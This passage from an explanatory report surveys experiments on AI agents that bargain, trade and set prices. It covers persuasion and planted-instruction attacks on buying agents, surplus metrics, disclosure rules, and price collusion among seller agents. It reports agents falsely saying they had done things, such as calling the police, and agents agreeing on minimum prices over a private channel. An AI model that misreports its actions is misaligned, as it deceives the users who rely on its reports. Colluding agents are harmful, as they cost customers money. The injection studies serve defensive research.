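| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

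The models rank in a similar order in the two columns, with a rank correlation of 0.83, so He and colleagues go too far in concluding that resisting persuasion and resisting planted instructions are independent abilities. Some of this similarity is expected, since the second condition also includes persuasion. But there are large exceptions, including some of the best models. Planted instructions made GPT-5.4 almost four times as easy to exploit and Opus 4.6 less than half as easy. An obvious attempt to give orders may have alerted Opus to the attack.

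GPT-6 resisted planted instructions much better than GPT-5.4 did, but it resisted persuasion only slightly better, with a difference of two tasks out of 160. Adding safety advice to GPT-5.4's own instructions cut the success rate of persuasion from 18.1% to 0.6%, but attacks using planted instructions still succeeded 45% of the time.

Even the more resistant agents seldom checked what they were told, and none of the 11 models verified more than 32% of the claims it could have checked. Some also said they had done things they had not, such as calling the police, so a user who read only the agent's messages could think it had handled the threat. Opus made 195 of these false claims over the 160 tasks, and GPT-6 made 54.

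Other tests also suggest that a model's resistance to planted instructions depends on how its maker trained it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants, in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than raw capability did. *INFUSE* (2026) found large differences between three small, inexpensive models. Attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 33.8% against the much older GPT-4o-mini, and 8.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Although Haiku resisted most attacks, its score on the tasks themselves fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

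An agent can also lose money to a plea that contains neither lies nor planted instructions. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one agent received $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, though it could donate if that seemed reasonable. Another agent then asked it for money for a cause. Across 1,049 games among 15 agents, which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, while which agent asked explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

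An agent's skill at asking for money did not predict how well it refused such requests. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the better agents at asking but gave away 30% of its own money, while Grok 4 gave away 0.3%. The agents that lost the least usually refused the first request.

Weak models are easy to manipulate by default, but training can make them much more or less vulnerable. After Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on dialogues in which it always did the persuading, the share it gave away rose from 12% to 84%. A company that trains a sales agent this way might not notice the change, because tests of harmful requests would not include an ordinary plea for money. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of refusal reduced the share it gave away from 95% to 1%. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to defend itself, which reduced the success rate of persuasion from 84.3% to 38.8%, close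 to the rate for Opus 4.6.

### What a surplus score misses

As with the bicycle, the price does not change the joint surplus, even if the price is zero. A shop that gave away all its snacks to people who valued them above cost would go bankrupt, but it would have a perfect deal rate and capture the whole joint surplus. The rice sold for $2.025 would score just as well on both measures.

Measuring each side's share would expose these two cases, but a hidden fault can distort the shares too. Suppose a car seller's minimum is $9,000, and a buyer would pay $12,000 for a sound car but only $7,000 for one with a bad transmission. The seller hides the fault and gets $11,000. A score based on the agents' initial limits shows a joint surplus of $3,000, with $1,000 going to the buyer. In fact, the buyer has lost $4,000 and the seller has gained $2,000, so the sale has destroyed $2,000 of value.

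The same problem can arise when false claims redirect a purchase. Bansal and colleagues value an order at twice its average price, provided that it includes everything the customer asked for. A plate with an average price of $11 is therefore worth $22 to a customer who wants it. If false awards lead the agent to choose a restaurant that charges $13 over one that charges $10, the customer's gain falls from $12 to $9, but the joint surplus stays the same if the two restaurants have equal costs. If the $13 restaurant also lacks the outdoor seating the customer required, the meal counts as worthless and the customer loses $13.

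Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in money. They showed shopping agents two matched products, one of which carried a seller's claim, and raised that product's price until the agents chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the claims and framings each won at least 95% of choices, so they looked equally powerful. But the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The models were mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, and newer models might respond differently to the same claims. A true claim about popularity may also tell a shopper something useful, so paying more for a product that carries one is not always a mistake.

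## Markets with many agents and different disclosure rules

Most of the agents described so far bargained in pairs. In a market with several buyers and sellers, an agent also has to choose a partner, and its outside option depends on what the other traders would offer. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built AgenticPay, a test that ranges from one buyer and one seller to markets with several of each. They first released it in February 2026, and the figures below come from a later version with newer models. The best of five models captured 54% of the available surplus.

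AgenticPay has 160 tasks based on real listings for online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Each model plays both the buyers and the sellers, who have 20 rounds to agree on a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease. Each agent knows only its own limit and how much it values each term. As in the parts contract, the price only divides the surplus, while the other terms can increase it.

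### Three ways to add up the gains

Suppose the best possible rental contract would create a joint surplus of $1,000. The agents could agree on a deal that gives the tenant and landlord $400 each, which falls $200 short of that maximum. They could also reach the full $1,000 with a deal that gives the landlord $900 and the tenant $100. AgenticPay divides each party's gain by the largest possible joint surplus and combines the two fractions in three ways.

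| Measure | Highest possible | Even deal (0.4 and 0.4) | Lopsided deal (0.9 and 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The sum of the gains is the joint surplus, and it is higher for the lopsided deal. The product, which the Nash bargaining solution maximizes, and the smaller gain are both higher for the even deal. The smaller gain does not measure how well the better-off party does, so it would stay at 0.10 if the landlord's gain fell from $900 to $500 and the tenant still got $100.

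The test's main score, out of 100, is based on the product, with 20 points for any valid deal and a small deduction for each round of delay. If reached in the first round, the even deal would score 71 and the lopsided one 49. The table below gives averages over all 160 tasks, counting failures as zero in the last three columns.

| Model | Headline score | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
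| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 42.3 | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.6 | 0.41 | 0.060 | 0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.8 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.1 | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.083 |
| InternVL3-38B | 22.9 | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.085 |

Gemini leads on every measure, but its lead over Claude depends partly on how the test values the terms. When the team rescored the same contracts with diminishing returns on each term, Claude's product was slightly higher, at 0.071 compared with 0.068. This checks how much the result depends on the scoring, but the agents had not bargained with those values in mind, so it doesn't show which would have done better under them.

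Liu, Gu and colleagues conclude that agents reach agreement easily but struggle to agree on a good contract. That seems right for the strongest models, but InternVL3 must have ended about half of its tasks without a valid deal, because its agreed contracts captured 57% of the possible surplus on average, while its average over all tasks was only 29%. Only 8% of its tasks ran out of time, so most of the other failures were presumably losing deals, which weak models also made in the supply contracts.

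Claude reached efficient contracts more often than GPT-5.4, but one side usually took most of the gain. Claude's contracts were on or very near the Pareto frontier 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4. The team then counted only frontier deals whose product was at least 0.20, which for a deal that captures the whole surplus means a split no more uneven than about 72 to 28. By that standard the two models were almost level, at 8.5% for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4.

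### What changes when the market grows

Headline scores fell when more buyers or sellers joined.

| Model | One buyer, one seller | Several buyers or sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 31.5 | 20.0 |

Some of this drop may not reflect worse bargaining. In the larger markets, the test compares each deal with the best one available to any pair, so two agents that bargain perfectly still lose points if they should have chosen other partners. The headline score also rewards equal splits, but a tenant who can choose among several landlords should get more than half, so competition would lower the score even if the agents bargained well. Uneven splits can't explain the whole drop, because Gemini's sum, which ignores the split, also fell, from 0.58 to 0.52.

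Keeping track of several counterparts seems to be hard. Each round, the agents write private notes about the other side's likely limit and tactics. Without these notes, Qwen3-VL lost 3.5 points in one-to-one bargaining and 5.7 in the larger markets.

### Telling agents about each other

If agents do badly because they can't guess what the other side wants, a market could simply tell them. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tried this in November 2026 with ten models, each playing against copies of itself at low reasoning effort. They used three games:

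- In the trade game, two agents swap units of two resources.
- In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item.
- In the double auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, and the auction matches them.

Under coarse disclosure, agents knew their own values and also learned either which resource the other side preferred, that a worthwhile price existed, or how buyers ranked by value and sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they learned everyone's exact numbers.

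The next table shows how results changed from coarse to full disclosure. For trade and auctions, it gives the percentage of the largest possible joint surplus. For bargaining with up to six messages, it gives a rescaled Nash product that is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. The bicycle sale at $92, where the seller gets 80% of the surplus, would score 0.64. "Rose" and "fell" mark results that the paper's discussion gives without a number.

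| Model | Trade | Bargaining | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | Fell |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% → 79.0% | Rose | Fell |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell in the auction, from 97% to 78%. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better there with full disclosure.

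One of the paper's trade cases shows how disclosing exact values can reduce the total gain. Agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and values each X at 10 and each Y at 90. Agent B has one unit of X and two of Y, and values each X at 60 and each Y at 40. If they swap two X for two Y, A gains 160 and B gains 40, for a total of 200. If B gives only one Y for the two X, A gains 70 and B gains 80, for a total of 150.

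B would prefer the second swap, but under coarse disclosure it knows only that A likes Y better than X. If A valued Y at 60 and X at 40, A would lose 20 from the second swap and refuse it. Once B knows A's real values, it can see that A would still gain, so it has a reason to insist on that swap.

GPT-6 Sol behaved similarly. When B had more to gain from such demands, full disclosure raised B's share of the possible surplus by 11.1 percentage points and cut A's by 22.5. The number of counteroffers that helped the proposer but lowered the total surplus rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation.

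Disclosing exact values instead of only rankings helped the models that had been missing good trades. With only rankings, GPT-6 Luna found 69% of the surplus and Claude Sonnet 5 found 72%, so both had much room to improve. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found more than 97%, so they could use the extra information for little except claiming a larger share for themselves. Even with full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol still found more of the pair's total surplus in this game than GPT-6 Luna did.

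### One offer or several

When agents bargained over one item, full disclosure often led to more deals but worse terms for one side. Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, so the joint surplus rose too, but its Nash score per completed deal fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The scores in the table cover only completed deals, so they don't reflect the higher deal rate.

The agent that spoke first had the advantage. With a limit of two messages, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or reject it. GPT-5.1 sellers that went first got 69% of the surplus per deal under coarse disclosure and 97% under full disclosure. When the buyer went first, the seller's share was 27% under coarse disclosure and 0.4% under full disclosure. With six messages, the agents had time to make counteroffers, and under full disclosure GPT-5.1 sellers got 75% when they started and 33% when they responded.

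Knowing the other side's limit is most useful to an agent that can make a final offer. When bargaining was restricted to two messages and the seller went first, giving the exact limits to the seller alone raised its gain for all ten models. When the buyer went first, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of them. The grocery agents often did badly despite knowing both limits. They had to name prices at the same time as their counterparts and could not make a final offer until the last round, if at all.

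Agents also held out as the deadline approached. GPT-5.1 made an offer in the fifth of its six messages in 17 of 30 negotiations under full disclosure, compared with 5 under coarse disclosure. In 13 of those 17 cases, the offer asked for more than GPT-5.1 had before, and its counterpart could no longer make a counteroffer.

### How auctions lose good trades

In the double auction, all the agents submit their prices at once and can't revise them. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and the auction stops at the first pair whose bid is lower.

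Suppose the auction pairs a buyer who values the item at 90 with a seller whose cost is 20. Under coarse disclosure, the buyer might bid 75 and the seller might ask 35, so they trade at 55 and create a surplus of 70. Under exact disclosure, each sees the other's value or cost and tries to get more of that surplus. The seller asks 70 but the buyer bids only 40, so they don't trade and neither gains anything.

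The models did roughly this. Under full disclosure, sellers of every model set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The bids and asking prices still ranked the traders well enough that they would have captured more than 99% of the surplus if every worthwhile pair had traded. Losses were greatest when even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin, perhaps because a large surplus makes aggressive bids and asking prices look safe.

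Revealing the traders' limits made outcomes worse, even though Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that agents lose worthwhile trades when neither side knows the other's limit. Disclosure removes the reason to exaggerate one's limit, but traders in this auction still have to aim for compatible prices without talking. Any price between 20 and 90 would suit both, and more bargaining skill doesn't help them choose one. The market captured 64% of the surplus with the larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and 92% with Claude Sonnet 5.

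The same thing can happen without disclosure. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) recreated a 1962 experiment in which human traders, each knowing only their own price limit, soon settled near the price that balances supply and demand. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had limits between $0.75 and $3.25. Six trades at about $2.00 would capture the full surplus of $7.50 per round. Agents could see past offers and improve on the best current bid or asking price.

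Averaged over five rounds, GPT-5.4 mini captured 87% of the surplus, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70% and GPT-5.4 53%. GPT-5.4 completed about three trades per round. Its agents improved their offers one cent at a time, so closing a 50-cent gap took 50 steps, but each round ended after 300 turns, or about 14 for each of the 22 traders. A longer round might have allowed more trades. But even though the agents could see the history of failed offers, GPT-5.4, unlike GPT-5.4 mini, did not improve steadily from round to round.

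Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to measure the effect of model size, and three models are too few to show a trend. But their results, like those of Erdogan and colleagues, show that a strong model can lower the joint surplus when its copies all hold out for a better price.

### Where exact information helps

When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of resources from two to ten, nine of the ten models captured more surplus with exact values than with rankings, and the tenth, GPT-6 Sol, did about equally well with either. GPT-5.1 captured 63.8% of the surplus with rankings and 80.4% with exact values. An agent can tell from a ranking which way to trade two resources, but with ten it also has to decide which ones to leave out.

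Disclosing exact values also helps when the bargaining range is narrow. The team paired four of the models with one another, and in bargaining with a small surplus, all six pairings got higher Nash scores under full disclosure. Knowing that an acceptable price exists helps little if the range is only a few dollars wide and neither side can find it in six messages. In the double auction, all six pairings did worse overall under full disclosure, so the lost trades also occurred when different models traded with each other.

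Another option is to give the exact values to a mediator. In a further experiment with four models, a third copy of the model acted as mediator and proposed a trade to maximize the total, which each party could privately accept or reject. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum. Direct negotiation over the same cases worked better with rankings alone. With little information, direct negotiation beat the mediator because the parties could learn from each other as they talked.

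A company might use this arrangement between its own departments. Strangers would find it harder to use because they would have to report their own values, whereas the experiment gave the mediator the true ones. Each would have a reason to exaggerate, which is the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite described.

### When the bargainers gain and others pay

Every measure in this section counts only the parties to the bargain. That is reasonable when two people swap books, but sellers can also make a deal with each other that harms their customers, whom these measures leave out.

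Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. All bought at the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximize their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One told the others at the start that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

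An invented example shows the harm. Suppose 90 people would buy at the competitive price of $11, but the sellers agree to charge $15, and only 60 people buy. If each unit costs $10, the sellers' combined profit rises from $90 to $300. The 60 remaining customers pay $240 more in total. The other 30 valued the product at about $2 more, on average, than the $11 price, so they lose $60 in all by not buying. Customers therefore lose $300, while the sellers gain $210. If a test scored only the sellers' agreement, the joint surplus would appear to have more than tripled.

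The size of the effect depends on which agents are in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly and compared those prices with the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two patient, only one with full market data | 7% |
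| Two patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patient agents had instructions to maximize profit over a long period. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly protected customers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Hiding one agent's past prices from the other protected them better, because an agent that can't tell when its rival has undercut it can't punish the price cut. Disclosure between sellers can therefore harm buyers by helping the sellers cooperate.

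Five sellers were enough to prevent lasting collusion in this experiment, but Anthropic saw lasting collusion in groups of up to eight. The private channel may explain some of the difference. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested markets with five buyers and five sellers, where the sellers could message one another, and found that sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers running on the same model.

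High prices alone don't prove collusion. Struski and colleagues point out that their traders often failed to reach the competitive price even when there was no sign of an agreement, so a price may stay high only because agents are slow to adjust. The evidence of collusion is stronger for Anthropic's agents with a private channel, since they wrote their agreement down.

How a company sets up its agent can also decide the outcome. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods. In such a market, most conventional pricing programs compete the price down to nearly the cost. Language-model agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that worked from a summary of their own profits, and only occasionally revised the range of prices they drew from,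 moved toward the competitive level when they faced each other. An authority that inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.
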